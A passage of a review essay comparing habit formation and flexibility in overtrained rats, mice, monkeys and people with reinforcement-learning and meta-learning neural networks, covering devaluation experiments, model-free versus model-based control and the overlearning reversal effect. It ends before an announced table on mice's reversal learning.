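# Does more training make neural agents more flexible or more habitual?

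## Habit, flexibility and what more training can mean

In the psychology of learning, a habit is an action that a situation triggers regardless of what the action's outcome is now worth. A goal-directed action is one that an animal or person chooses because they expect an outcome they currently value. Practice seems to turn goal-directed actions into habits. Rats with a little training on a lever press it less once the food it delivers has lost its appeal, while rats with a great deal of training often keep pressing. These results don't by themselves show that artificial neural networks, which go through far more repetitions, also become habitual.

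Research on such networks has often found the reverse. Networks that train for longer, at larger scale or on more varied tasks frequently adapt faster to something new, and a few behave as if they plan. It is unclear whether these findings conflict with the rat experiments, because "training" and "flexibility" can each mean several things. A rat that presses one lever for fifteen days and a language model that learns from a large part of the internet have both had a lot of training, but of very different kinds.

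### Habits and goal-directed actions

The distinction grew out of an old argument about what animals learn when they work for a reward, which Drummond and Niv (2024), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, trace to the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Edward Tolman. Thorndike held that reward stamps in a link between a stimulus and a response, but is not itself part of what the animal learns. Tolman held that animals learn which action leads to which outcome. A rat that no longer wants the food should therefore stop working for it if Tolman was right, but carry on if Thorndike was, because the link between stimulus and response is unchanged.

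In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) call an action goal-directed only if it reflects knowledge of what it leads to and the outcome is desirable at the moment of choice. Experimenters can test for the knowledge by making food equally available whether or not the animal presses a lever, and seeing whether pressing declines. To test for the desire, they make the outcome less desirable without changing what the action leads to, a procedure known as outcome devaluation.

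A devaluation experiment has three phases. First, the rat learns to press a lever for food. Drummond and Niv give four daily sessions as an example of short training and fifteen as an example of extensive training. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by injecting it after a meal with lithium chloride, which makes it feel ill. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing brings no food. If food did arrive during this test, the rat could learn from it that pressing now brings something unpleasant, and even a habit would fade. Without food, the rat can respond to the devaluation only by combining two things it learned separately: that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. Unrewarded pressing declines anyway, so experimenters compare it with an action or a group of animals whose food kept its value.

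Persistence in this test counts as habit only if the devaluation worked. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that in several experiments on people it often did not, and that many participants who looked habitual still wanted the food. A habit can also follow the situation closely while taking no account of what the outcome is worth. Drummond and Niv observe that someone who walks home on autopilot still turns at the correct corner.

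### A lever and a pellet

Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, offers a more exact version of this contrast. A model-based agent has a model of which situations follow from which actions, how often, and what each situation is worth. It uses this model to work out the consequences of its options when it has to choose. A model-free agent keeps one number for each action in each situation, which summarises the reward that action has led to in the past, and favours the action with the highest number. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan identified goal-directed behaviour with model-based control and habit with model-free control. This is a theory about habits rather than a definition of them, because a habit in Thorndike's sense needs only a link from situation to response,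 with no value attached.

Suppose a lever yields a pellet half the time, and the pellet is worth 1. Both agents value a press at 0.5, the model-based agent by multiplying 0.5 by 1 and the model-free agent by averaging the rewards from many presses. Now the pellet becomes worthless. The model-based agent multiplies 0.5 by 0 and gets 0 without pressing the lever again. The model-free agent's stored value is still 0.5, because it hasn't pressed the lever since the pellet lost its value.

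Correction comes press by press. After each one, a standard model-free agent compares the reward *r* with its stored value *Q* and moves *Q* a fraction η (the learning rate) of the way towards it:

*Q* ← *Q* + η(*r* − *Q*)

With η at 0.1, the first worthless press lowers the value from 0.5 to 0.45 and the second lowers it to 0.405. The value falls below half its old level after seven presses and below 0.05 after twenty-two. A higher learning rate shortens this delay but cannot remove it. The deeper problem, as Drummond and Niv explain, is that a single number combines the pellet's worth with its probability. A value of 0.5 could come from a pellet worth 1 that arrives half the time or from a pellet worth 0.5 that always arrives. The agent has no separate term for the pellet's worth that it could set to zero.

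Stored values remain in use because they need little computation. If every step offers two actions, looking ten steps ahead means considering 1,024 sequences, whereas a stored value needs only a lookup. The successor representation, described in *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), is one method between these two. It stores how often each future situation is likely to follow and keeps the value of those situations in a separate record. In the lever example, an agent using this method would store "half a pellet per press" and multiply that by a pellet's current value.

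The three differ in how they respond to two changes in the same task. Either the pellet becomes worthless, or it keeps its worth but the agent visits the food tray and finds a cover blocking it. The table gives the value each agent puts on a press immediately after each change, before it presses again.

| Agent | What it stores | Pellet made worthless | Tray found blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Each step from lever to tray to pellet, and the pellet's worth | 0 | 0 |
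| Successor representation | Expected pellets per press, and the pellet's worth | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model-free | The value of a press | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent can therefore pass a devaluation test without planning, so a pass is weaker evidence of planning than a failure is evidence of a stored value.

### Learning in weights and learning in activity

A neural network's weights are numbers that set how strongly each unit influences others. Each optimisation step in training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce errors or increase reward. While the network runs, its units also take on temporary values, called its activity. In a recurrent network, this activity carries over from one moment to the next and serves as a memory. A transformer, the design behind most language models, instead draws on its context, the text or other material in its current input. Both kinds of network can change their behaviour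 in response to recent events while their weights stay fixed. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, separate the effects of context from those of the weights with a fresh start, a new conversation with nothing carried over, after which only what the weights carry remains.

Meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL, uses reward to train a network on many related tasks until it can learn a new one through changes in its activity, without changes to its weights. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network on a series of two-armed bandits, games in which two levers pay out with different, unknown probabilities. The probabilities changed with each new game, which lasted 100 trials. On every trial the network received its last action, the last reward and the trial number.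 After 20,000 games, Wang and colleagues froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new games. It still shifted towards the better lever within each game. It lost less reward to bad choices than two standard algorithms for the problem, but more than a third algorithm that is close to the theoretical best. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the input, performance dropped to chance. The network needed two million trials of training to become able to learn a new game in under 100 trials.

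*Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as slow reinforcement learning giving rise to a separate, faster kind. Something similar may happen in brains. Hattori and colleagues studied a reversal learning task, in which the rewarded and unrewarded options swap. They found that improvement across sessions depended on synaptic changes in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, while learning within a session depended on that region's ongoing activity. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) counts this as evidence for the meta-RL account.

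In-context learning is learning in activity by a sequence model, from examples or experience in its input. A language model given the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 6, and 4 and 12, followed by a lone 5, should answer 15. If the pairs in a new conversation follow a doubling rule, the same weights should yield 10. Brown and colleagues introduced the term in 2020 for language models that take on a new task from a few examples or an instruction, and *Nested Learning* (2025) widens it to any model that adapts to a given context. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) points to an earlier example, a recurrent network that Hochreiter and colleagues had trained to do regression this way by 2001. The same article treats in-context learning in language models as an unsurprising product of meta-learning, because predicting the next word across highly varied text is already training on many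 tasks with feedback about errors.

What long training fixes in a network's weights may be a response or a procedure for finding the response. A rat's habit is a poor guide to a network that has learned such a procedure, because the fixed procedure makes the network adapt.

### Four meanings of more training

The bandit network could have been trained more in at least four ways, and there is no reason to expect the same result from each.

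More training can mean more repetitions of a single task. Had Wang and colleagues used the same two levers with the same odds for all 20,000 games, the network could have earned its reward by storing the better lever in its weights, without using anything that happened during play. This is the closest match to overtraining in animals, in which an animal keeps practicing the same action for the same reward well after learning it. The drawback appears when the task changes. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that a recurrent network that has learned from the trajectories of one dynamical system typically predicts less accurately when the trajectories come from a different one.

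More training can also mean more varied tasks. When the better lever changes from game to game, a fixed preference doesn't help, so the weights have to let the agent learn which lever is better during each game. Task variety, meaning the number of different tasks and how much they differ, seems to matter for people too. *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) describes a comparison in which people and transformers learned to match labels to images. Both relied mainly on the current context when the data were diverse, and relied more on memory when the data were repetitive.

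More training can also mean more optimisation steps on a fixed set of tasks. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, varied the number of tasks and the number of steps independently. In one setting, each task was an urn with its own mix of balls, and a transformer saw a series of draws and predicted the next. It could do this by identifying which training urn the draws came from, or by estimating the mix from the draws themselves, which also works for new urns. Adding urns while holding the steps constant made the transformer rely more on estimation. Adding steps, at intermediate numbers of urns, shifted it back towards relying on memorised urns. Both changes count as "more training", but they can have opposite effects.

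Finally, a larger model has not necessarily had more training, though people often describe it that way. A bandit network with ten times as many units, trained on the same 20,000 games, has had no extra experience. Developers tend to enlarge models and their training data together, so comparing a small commercial model with a large one rarely shows whether size or data made the difference.

### Four measures of flexibility

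Animal researchers define habit by the response to devaluation. They test whether behaviour adjusts to a change in an outcome's value before the agent has had any chance to experience the changed outcome as a result of its action.

Speed of adaptation to changed rules is a separate measure, counted in the trials or errors that pass before behaviour fits the new situation. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which *Sparks of cognitive flexibility* (2025) treats as the classic example, people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Reversal learning is a simpler version. Because these tests allow feedback, a model-free agent can do very well on them. With a learning rate of 0.9, the agent in the lever example would cut its stored value from 0.5 to 0.05 after a single worthless press, yet it would still fail a devaluation test completely. Fast adaptation can also come from latent-state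 inference, in which an agent works out which of a few familiar hidden situations it is in and uses the response it has already learned for it. Wurgaft and colleagues' transformer did much the same when it matched draws to a memorised urn. Such an agent switches quickly between situations it knows but may have no useful response to a new one.

Signs of planning come mostly from tasks in which a stored value and a model favour different choices. In the two-step task that Dolan and Dayan describe, a first choice usually leads to one particular second stage and occasionally to another. Suppose option A happens to lead to the stage that normally follows option B, and the agent receives a reward there. A model-free agent becomes more likely to choose A again, because A came before the reward. A model-based agent becomes more likely to choose B, because B leads to that stage more reliably. However,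 Botvinick and colleagues report that behaviour resembling model-based control can emerge in networks trained with a purely model-free algorithm, so the choices alone do not show which computation produced them.

Ease of retraining is how readily further optimisation can change a network's weights so that it does something different. A network can be hard to retrain but adapt quickly through changes in its activity, or the reverse. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish an ability, what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, from a disposition, what it does when its abilities are intact. An agent that keeps pressing for a worthless pellet shows a disposition, and may learn to stop within minutes once it experiences the consequences. The reinforcement-learning agents that Nikishin and colleagues studied had lost an ability. After fitting too closely to their earliest experience, they learned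 the rest of their task worse than identical agents with ordinary training.

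## Overtraining and habit in rats and people

The comparison between heavily trained machines and habitual animals goes back to an experiment in *Variations in the sensitivity of instrumental responding to reinforcer devaluation* (Adams, 1982). Hungry rats learned to press a lever for food pellets, and some made 100 rewarded presses while others made 500. Half of each group then received lithium chloride injections after eating the pellets and came to avoid them. The other half received the pellets and injections at separate times and still liked the pellets. When the rats were given the lever again, but no pellets, the aversion reduced pressing in those trained with 100 rewarded presses but made little difference in those trained with 500.

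Dickinson (1985), in *Actions and habits*, took this as evidence that practice makes an action independent of its goal's current value. He proposed an explanation that Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, calls the rate correlational view. A rat that is still learning presses at a varying rate, and gets more pellets when it presses more. After long practice it presses steadily, so it has little chance to notice that pressing more brings more pellets. The same idea explains why habits develop sooner when pellets become available after a certain time than when they arrive after a certain number of presses. Pressing twice as fast doubles the pellets when they depend on the number of presses, but adds few when they depend on time. Bouton notes that few experiments have tested whether this mechanism turns practised actions into habits.

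### How much practice a habit takes

Other laboratories have found the overtraining effect too. Bar Or and Klavir (2021), in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*, trained mice on two levers with two rewards and found that an extensively practised action no longer adapted when its reward lost value. But the effect doesn't always appear. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) mentions a failure to replicate it in animals, and Kosaki and Dickinson found that rats with a choice between two responses during training stayed goal-directed even after extensive practice.

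Bouton's laboratory found that the number of rewarded presses is a poor predictor of whether a rat forms a habit. When rats can press freely for a whole session, about 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit. The laboratory then trained rats for 4, 22 or 66 sessions in which pressing earned pellets only during a 30-second tone. All three groups pressed less after acquiring an aversion to the pellets, which indicates that their pressing had not become a habit. The longest training included roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, almost three times as many as had produced a habit without the tone.

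The difference seems to depend on how reliably the tone predicted food. Pellets became available at random times, so about half the tones ended without one. In the next experiment, some rats earned at least one pellet during every tone, while others still earned pellets during only half of them. Both groups had the same number of rewarded presses, but only the rats with the reliable tone became habitual. Two further experiments with six-second tones had the same overall result, even though the rats with the unreliable tone got extra, unrewarded trials in one of them. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is certain, and that an action performed without attention is a habit. Reliability mattered much less when the cue was the lever sliding into the box, perhaps because rats notice it easily.

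### Why practice should matter at all

Stored values alone don't explain why a habit should need practice, because an agent that chooses by them ignores devaluation after ten presses just as it does after a thousand. Adams's briefly trained rats did adjust to devaluation, so something other than a stored value must have guided them. Further practice must then have changed what controlled the behavior.

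Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) explained the change by proposing that the brain has both a planned and a stored estimate of an action's value, tracks how uncertain each estimate is, and acts on the less uncertain one.

Early in training, planning is more reliable than stored values because the rat can use whatever it learns about the lever or the food directly in its next calculation. A stored value takes longer to become reliable because it depends on other stored values. The value of pressing the lever, for example, depends on the value of approaching the food tray, which the rat is still learning. Practice makes both planned and stored estimates more certain, but planning over several steps is laborious, and the brain makes errors in it that practice cannot remove. Eventually the stored value becomes more certain than the planned estimate and guides the rat's behavior instead.

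As an invented example, suppose that after *n* rewarded presses the uncertainty of the stored value is 4/*n*, and that of planning is 1/*n* plus a fixed 0.01 for errors of calculation. After 100 presses the stored value has an uncertainty of 0.04 and planning 0.02, so the rat plans. After 500 presses the figures are 0.008 and 0.012, so the rat relies on the stored value. The two uncertainties are equal at 300 presses. The theory predicts that the rat will adjust if the pellet is devalued before then, but will keep pressing if it is devalued later, because devaluation hasn't changed the stored value.

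The theory can also explain why rats with two actions and two rewards tend to stay goal-directed. They have less experience of each action, so the stored values take longer to become reliable.

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, removed reward from the habit altogether. In their model, performing an action in a situation makes the same action more likely there in future, whether or not it paid. Each action has a habit strength *H*, which changes on every occasion:

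*H* ← *H* + α(*a* − *H*)

Here *a* is 1 if the animal performed the action and 0 if it did something else, and α sets how fast habits form. The rule has the same form as the rule for updating a stored value, but uses *a* in place of the reward. With α at 0.002, a rat that always presses has a habit strength of 0.18 after 100 presses and 0.63 after 500. A separate goal-directed system works out what each action is currently worth. A third component sets the balance between the two systems, giving habit more weight as habits grow stronger and less when outcomes depend closely on what the animal does. At first the goal-directed system makes the rat press to get food, and the repeated pressing builds a habit that later keeps the rat pressing.

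When an animal repeats an action that brings nothing good, one theory predicts that the action's stored value falls, and the other predicts that the habit gets stronger. Some recent experiments on people support the repetition theory. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, varied how often participants made a response separately from how much it was worth. More frequent responses became stronger habits, and this kind of habit had little relation to measures that define habit by value. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) fitted a computational model to people's responses and also found that habits grew through repetition alone. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because Bouton's rats with the unreliable tone pressed the lever for session after session without forming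 a habit. Any account based on repetition also has to explain why the reliability of the reward mattered.

### Overtraining in people

For years the main evidence that overtraining produces habits in people came from one experiment. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) had people press keys for snacks in a brain scanner. An abstract image on the screen showed which key was active and which snack it could earn. Sixteen people trained for one day and fifteen for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant, and pressed the keys again in a test that gave no snacks. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, while the three-day group kept pressing for it as before.

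de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce a habit by overtraining, and failed each time. Two of the attempts were close copies of Tricomi's experiment without the scanner.

| Task | People | Training compared | How the outcome lost its worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue | Experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist |
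| Pressing a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
| Pressing keys for coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per cue | Participants learned that some coins now cost them points |
| Pressing keys for snacks, New York | 64 | One or three days, averaging 1,897 or 8,642 presses | Participants ate their fill of one snack |
| Pressing keys for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | One or three days, averaging 2,105 or 11,407 presses | Participants ate their fill of one snack |

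In all five experiments people cut back on the response that no longer served a purpose, and longer training did not reliably make them cut back less. In the shock experiment, pedal presses fell by an average of 74% for the wrist that was now safe and by 2% for the other. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training, but people with 96 trials per cue were, if anything, more sensitive to devaluation than people with 48, whereas habit formation would make them less sensitive. de Wit and colleagues describe the two longer schedules as 8-fold and 16-fold increases in repetition, but their trial counts give 12-fold and 24-fold increases. In the coin and snack experiments, the data were about four times as likely if training made no difference to the effect of devaluation as if it did.

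Practice may still affect habits in people despite these results. The training was short compared with the time everyday habits take to form. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average, and up to 254 for some. Practice may also have built habits that participants were able to suppress. In earlier work, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept avoiding a harmless shock after extended training, while healthy volunteers stopped. Both groups may have formed the habit, with only the volunteers able to override it. Someone who fails a devaluation test may have a strong habit or weak goal-directed control, and the test alone can't be used to determine which.

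Other experiments have also failed to show that more training makes people more habitual. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* (2019) gave some participants five times as much avoidance training as others, in a single session, and found no increase in habit. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* found no effect of repetition on habitual responding, although people with more practice said that their responses felt more automatic. Pool and colleagues repeated Tricomi's experiment at several sites, and Gera and colleagues repeated it inside a scanner to test whether the stress of being scanned had produced the original result. In both studies, the one-day and three-day groups responded similarly to devaluation.

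Pool and colleagues offered another explanation for their null result: one day of training might make a habit as strong as it can get, so two more days could not strengthen it. When they sorted participants by how much each had changed their behaviour, most people in both groups had hardly changed it at all. Gera and colleagues found a similar pattern and came to the same conclusion. If they are right, the experiment produces habits very well but can't be used to study how habits grow.

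Vázquez-Millán and colleagues blame weak devaluation instead. Participants knew they didn't have to eat the snacks they earned, so someone who was full could reasonably keep pressing to have a snack later. The 2026 experiment replaced snacks with gold bars and diamonds that stood for money. After one or three days of training, participants learned that one of the two would now reduce their earnings. In the one-day group, 31 of 55 people (56%) stopped pressing for it, compared with 40 of 52 (77%) in the three-day group. The group with more training was more sensitive to the outcome, perhaps because its members knew the task better and found the new instructions less confusing. Such familiarity may be one reason extra training sometimes helps animals and people adapt faster.

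This result is difficult to square with the idea that one day produces a maximal habit, at least in this task. One possible objection is that a blunt warning about losing money prompts people to think, whereas a full stomach does not. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reply that the tasks that do detect an effect of practice in people also rely on explicit instructions. They also reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's studies and found that people who still liked the devalued snack tended to change their behaviour less. The correlations were modest, at 0.20 and 0.28 in those studies and 0.32 in their own experiment. Weak devaluation therefore probably explains some of the persistence, but correlations of this size leave much of it unexplained. Part of the rest may come from how people were classified. In their own data, some people who never pressed for the devalued reward were counted as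 insensitive to its devaluation, because they had pressed so little during training that their behaviour could hardly change.

Practice has a clearer effect on people when they have to hurry. Hardwick and colleagues taught participants to give a particular response to each of four symbols, in one session or over four days, and then changed the correct response for two of them. People with four days of practice gave the old response more often, but only when they had very little time to prepare. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) also reports an overtraining effect in a game where people chose between the arms of a maze. Practice seems to strengthen a response in people, but they can usually hold it back if they have a moment to think. Participants in the snack experiments had time to think because they could press at their own pace.

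### Returning a habit to goal-directed control

Habits can also be reversed in rats. In *Unexpected food outcomes can return a habit to goal-directed action*, Bouton, Broomer and colleagues (2020) trained rats to press a lever until pressing became habitual. Some of the rats then received a different food for a single session, either sucrose instead of grain or grain instead of sucrose. The experimenters next made the original food unattractive. Rats whose food had not changed kept pressing, as habitual rats do, while those whose food had changed pressed less.

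The surprise didn't need to involve the lever. In another of these experiments, the rats already had both the habit and the aversion when some of them unexpectedly got a different kind of pellet in their home cage for 30 minutes just before the test. This made them press less for the food they now disliked. They had no further training on the lever between the surprise and the test, so they must have kept their knowledge of what the lever produced while they were pressing out of habit, and the unexpected food brought it back into use.

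A change of surroundings can also make a habitual action goal-directed again. Steinfeld and Bouton trained rats to press a lever, first briefly in one box, so that pressing was goal-directed, and then at length in a second box with a different look, feel and smell, until it became a habit. They then made the food unattractive in both boxes. The rats kept pressing in the second box but cut back in the first. In a further experiment, rats also cut back in a third box where they had never pressed the lever before, so only the goal-directed action had carried over to a new place.

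Bouton compares this with extinction, in which an animal stops responding because the reward no longer comes. Extinction suppresses the original learning without erasing it, and the old response often returns when the animal moves somewhere else. Bouton argues that a habit likewise suppresses goal-directed control in the place where the animal formed it. This counts against a recent model by Perez and Dickinson, in which habit learning erases the animal's knowledge of what its action leads to. It also suggests another explanation for the failures with people, who may have formed habits that some feature of the test then switched off. But nobody has identified such a feature, and most of the evidence for these reversals comes from one laboratory's work with rats.

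### Apparent habits without a habit system

Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023), in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, question whether persistence after overtraining shows a habit. They simulated a version of the rat experiment with an agent that always plans and stores no action values. The agent assumes that its world may work differently on different occasions, so it sorts its experiences into groups, called latent causes, and learns a separate model of what leads to what for each group. To act, it uses cues such as the presence of a lever to judge which group its current situation belongs to, then plans with that group's model. This is a form of latent-state inference, except that the agent can add a new group when events don't fit any it already has.

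The agent first had 30 or 60 trials in which pressing a lever led to a pellet and eating the pellet led to pleasure. It then had 15 trials, without the lever, in which eating the pellet led to illness. After 30 training trials, the agent mostly treated the illness as new information about a familiar situation, so it revised its existing model and pressed less when the lever came back. After 60 trials, it had seen so many good pellets that a bad one was very surprising, and it more often inferred that it had entered a different situation. It then grouped the illness separately and left the old model unchanged. When the lever came back, the agent used the old model again, in which pellets were still pleasant, and pressed about as much as an agent that had never associated the pellets with illness.

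Experimenters usually check that devaluation worked by offering the rat free pellets at the end. If the rat refuses them but still presses the lever, they conclude that pressing is a habit. The simulated agent also refused the pellets but still pressed the lever. It refused them after both amounts of training because a pellet without a lever resembled the illness trials, so the agent used the model in which pellets were bad. It planned every press, but it did not use what it had learned about the pellets making it ill when the lever was present.

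If real rats do the same, overtraining makes them more confident about how the world works when the lever is present, and therefore quicker to treat an exception as belonging to a different situation. They would still be thinking about outcomes. The simulation shows only that this is possible, and Garrett and colleagues think that brains probably use simple stored responses as well. Their explanation fits Adams's experiment, because he devalued the pellets with illness. It fits poorly when the experimenter devalues food by letting the rat eat its fill, because the rat is still full when it reaches the lever and its fullness should discourage it from pressing. It also doesn't easily explain why overtrained animals keep pressing when food no longer depends on the lever, since an agent that inferred a new situation would have no reason to expect pressing to produce food there.

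## When more training makes animals and people adapt faster

While the devaluation experiments changed what a reward was worth, an older line of research changed what an animal had to do to get the same reward. Extra practice often made animals adapt faster to this change. Practice on a single problem sometimes helped, but practice on many problems, or on one that kept changing, helped more reliably.

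### The overlearning reversal effect

In 1953 the psychologist L. S. Reid trained three groups of rats to choose between black and white in a Y-shaped maze. One group stopped after nine correct choices out of ten, including the last five. Another had 50 more trials, and the third had 150 more. Reid then reversed the task, so the rats had to choose the colour they had learned to avoid. The rats with 150 extra trials learned the reversal fastest. Psychologists named this the overlearning reversal effect. Sweller (1972), in *Effects of Initial Discrimination Training on Subsequent Shift Learning*, writes that the effect drew great interest, partly because the leading theory of learning at the time could not easily explain it.

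Stored values can't easily explain it either. Suppose a rat's value for choosing black starts at 0, and each reward moves it a tenth of the way towards 1. The value is 0.65 after 10 rewarded choices and 0.99 after 40. If the rat gives up on black once the value drops below 0.3, that takes 8 unrewarded choices in the first case and 12 in the second. Extra practice should therefore slow the reversal.

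For several years almost every experiment found the effect, but from about 1962 many did not. D'Amato and Schiff ran eight experiments in which rats had to tell a dim light from a bright one. They varied the size of the reward, the time between trials and the strain of rat, but overtraining made no difference in any experiment. Other laboratories found that overtraining slowed reversal, mostly when rats had to learn a location rather than a visual cue.

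In 1969 Nicholas Mackintosh concluded from the published results that overtraining speeds up reversal only when the discrimination is difficult and the reward on each trial is large. His own experiments supported this. Overtraining had no effect on a left-right reversal, whatever the reward size. Of two visual tasks, one easy and one difficult, it sped up reversal only in the difficult one with the large reward. But Sweller lists two experiments that found the effect in location tasks, and two that failed to find it despite a difficult task and a large reward.

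One of the failures came from a task that resembles the lever experiments on habit. Hornbuckle (1966), in *Overlearning and Reversal of a Successive Discrimination Task*, trained sixteen rats to press a bar for food, with a light signalling whether pressing would produce any. Half of them then had 50% more trials than they had needed to learn the task. When the signals' meanings were swapped, these rats learned the reversal more slowly than the others and were slower to start responding to the signal that had previously meant no food.

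Hornbuckle thought this fitted an explanation by D'Amato and Jagoda. In a maze, an overtrained rat rarely enters the wrong arm, so its aversion to that arm has time to fade, which makes the reversal easier. In Hornbuckle's task the wrong signal kept appearing, so the aversion could not fade. D'Amato and Jagoda had also shown that the effect disappeared if they forced rats into the wrong arm during overtraining. But Sutherland and Mackintosh objected that forcing a rat into an arm may itself make the arm unpleasant.

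### Learning which cues matter

In *More rapid reversal learning following overtraining in the rat*, Dhawan, Tait and Brown (2019) had 22 rats dig for cereal in one of two bowls. The bowls differed in their smell and in the material that filled them, but only one of these features showed where the food was. Each rat continued until it had chosen correctly six times in a row, which took about 11 trials. Half then had 30 more trials before the researchers swapped which smell or material marked the food. The overtrained rats learned the reversal in 11.2 trials on average, compared with 16.5 for the others.

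The overtrained rats were slower to abandon the old choice, making an average of 3.9 errors before their first correct choice, against 1.6 in the other group. In the second, third and fourth trials of the reversal, they came across the newly baited bowl first 17 times, and on 14 of those occasions they left it and dug in the old one. The other rats did this on 5 of 15 occasions. If the experiment had ended there, the overtrained rats would have looked less flexible.

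The overtrained rats made up the lost time afterwards. After their first correct choice, rats with less training chose more or less at random for another 8.7 trials before they settled on the right bowl, compared with only 1.2 trials for the overtrained rats. Seven of the eleven overtrained rats made no errors after their first correct choice, compared with one of the eleven others. Reid had found in 1953 that his most heavily trained rats also kept to the old colour for longer but were less likely to fall back on always choosing the same side.

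Dhawan and colleagues explain this pattern by attention, an idea that Mackintosh and others had developed in the 1960s. A rat in this task has to learn that smell matters and the digging material does not, and also which smell means food. Overtraining strengthens both lessons. After a reversal, smell still shows where the food is, but the other smell now means food. An overtrained rat therefore takes longer to give up the old smell, but then tries the other one. A rat with less training may go back to testing materials or positions.

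This account also explains why the effect depends on a difficult task. Rats in a maze tend to use location from the start, so overtraining can do little to increase their attention to it. They are less likely to start with brightness, which leaves more room for overtraining to help. The bowl task is quick to learn, but it is difficult in this sense because rats start with no preference for the feature that matters. The account has more trouble explaining Mackintosh's other condition, a large reward, and Sweller thought that no single theory could yet explain it.

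If overtraining narrows attention, it should also make it harder to learn about a feature that used to be irrelevant. Dhawan and colleagues tested this by switching which kind of cue, smell or digging material, showed where the food was, using new smells and materials. Rats overtrained on smell needed 14.5 trials to learn which material to dig in, compared with 9.4 for rats without the extra training. The groups differed this way only when the switch was from smell to material. The same 30 extra trials had made the overtrained rats faster at reversing a choice, so Dhawan and colleagues argue that reversal speed does not measure a general capacity for flexible thinking.

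Thirty extra trials in one session is also far less practice than rats receive in experiments on habit. The effect may depend on how thoroughly an animal has learned a problem rather than on the number of repetitions. In his own experiments, Sweller found the effect even in an easy left-right task, as long as the comparison group had stopped training at a low standard of accuracy. When he added rats with still less training, the relation between initial training and reversal speed was curved, which suggests that reversal may be slowest after moderate practice.

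Sweller found a similar pattern in people. Those who had learned a task with numbers to the usual standard could reverse it after one trial, while those who had stopped at a very low standard took longer. In another experiment, people worked through a series of related tasks. Those held to a higher standard on every task learned each one faster than the last, while those held to a lower standard eventually could not solve the new task at all. These experiments show that thorough learning helps people more than incomplete learning does, but not what happens when people keep practising something they already know well.

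### Learning how to learn

Harry Harlow's monkeys improved in a different way. In his 1949 experiment, a monkey chose between two objects, one of which had a reward under it. After a number of trials with one pair, Harlow replaced it with two new objects, and he repeated this for 344 problems. The monkey had to guess on the first trial with each new pair, but it could work out the correct choice for the second trial from whether it had found the reward.

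Medin (1972), in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, reports that the monkeys' second choice on each problem was correct 52% of the time in the first eight problems, hardly better than guessing, and more than 90% of the time in the last 112. By then the monkeys needed only one trial to solve most new problems. Harlow called this a learning set, which he defined as "learning how to learn efficiently in the situations the animal frequently encounters" (quoted in Thomas, 2012, *Learning set formation and conceptualization*). Researchers have since given a version of the task to a recurrent network.

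The monkeys could do this with a simple rule: stay with an object if it brought a reward, and switch to the other if it did not. Medin argued that they might not need to grasp that rule in the abstract. He preferred a theory in which an animal's choices depend on feedback from the rewards it expects, and this way of choosing carries over from one pair of objects to the next. No object stayed correct from one problem to the next, so in either case the monkeys improved with practice by making better use of the first trial.

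A large number of training trials was not enough by itself to help monkeys with new problems. Medin describes monkeys that had 2,000 trials on only six pairs of objects and then did about as well on new problems as monkeys with no earlier training. In another experiment, monkeys were trained on 216 problems that used every possible pairing of just four objects, so an object that was correct in one problem was often wrong in another. These monkeys did very well on new objects straight away. Chimpanzees trained on a single problem in which the correct choice was repeatedly reversed also transferred the skill to new problems. A small set of objects may therefore be enough if the correct choice keeps changing, although a later experiment found that monkeys that had seen only new objects did better than monkeys that had seen many repeats.

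Later studies found that monkeys can remember individual problems well, although Harlow doubted that his monkeys still remembered the ones they had solved. Medin cites experiments in which monkeys had almost perfect recall a day after only six trials on each problem, and another in which monkeys trained extensively on 72 pairs were still about 90% correct after one to seven months.

### Mice that expect reversals

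*Emergence of rapid value inference through meta-reinforcement learning* (Lee, Hennig and colleagues, 2026) examined how an animal's brain might change as it gets better at reversals. The researchers taught mice that one odour came before sweetened water and another before nothing, and used licking during the odour as a sign that a mouse expected water. In the stable task, the meanings of the odours never changed. In the reversing task, they swapped halfway through each 200-trial session. Each new session began with the arrangement that had ended the last one, so remembering it helped the mice.

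After at least 12 days of the reversing task, the mice adjusted much faster than inexperienced mice. The table gives the time constant of the change in licking, which measures how many trials the adjustment took.

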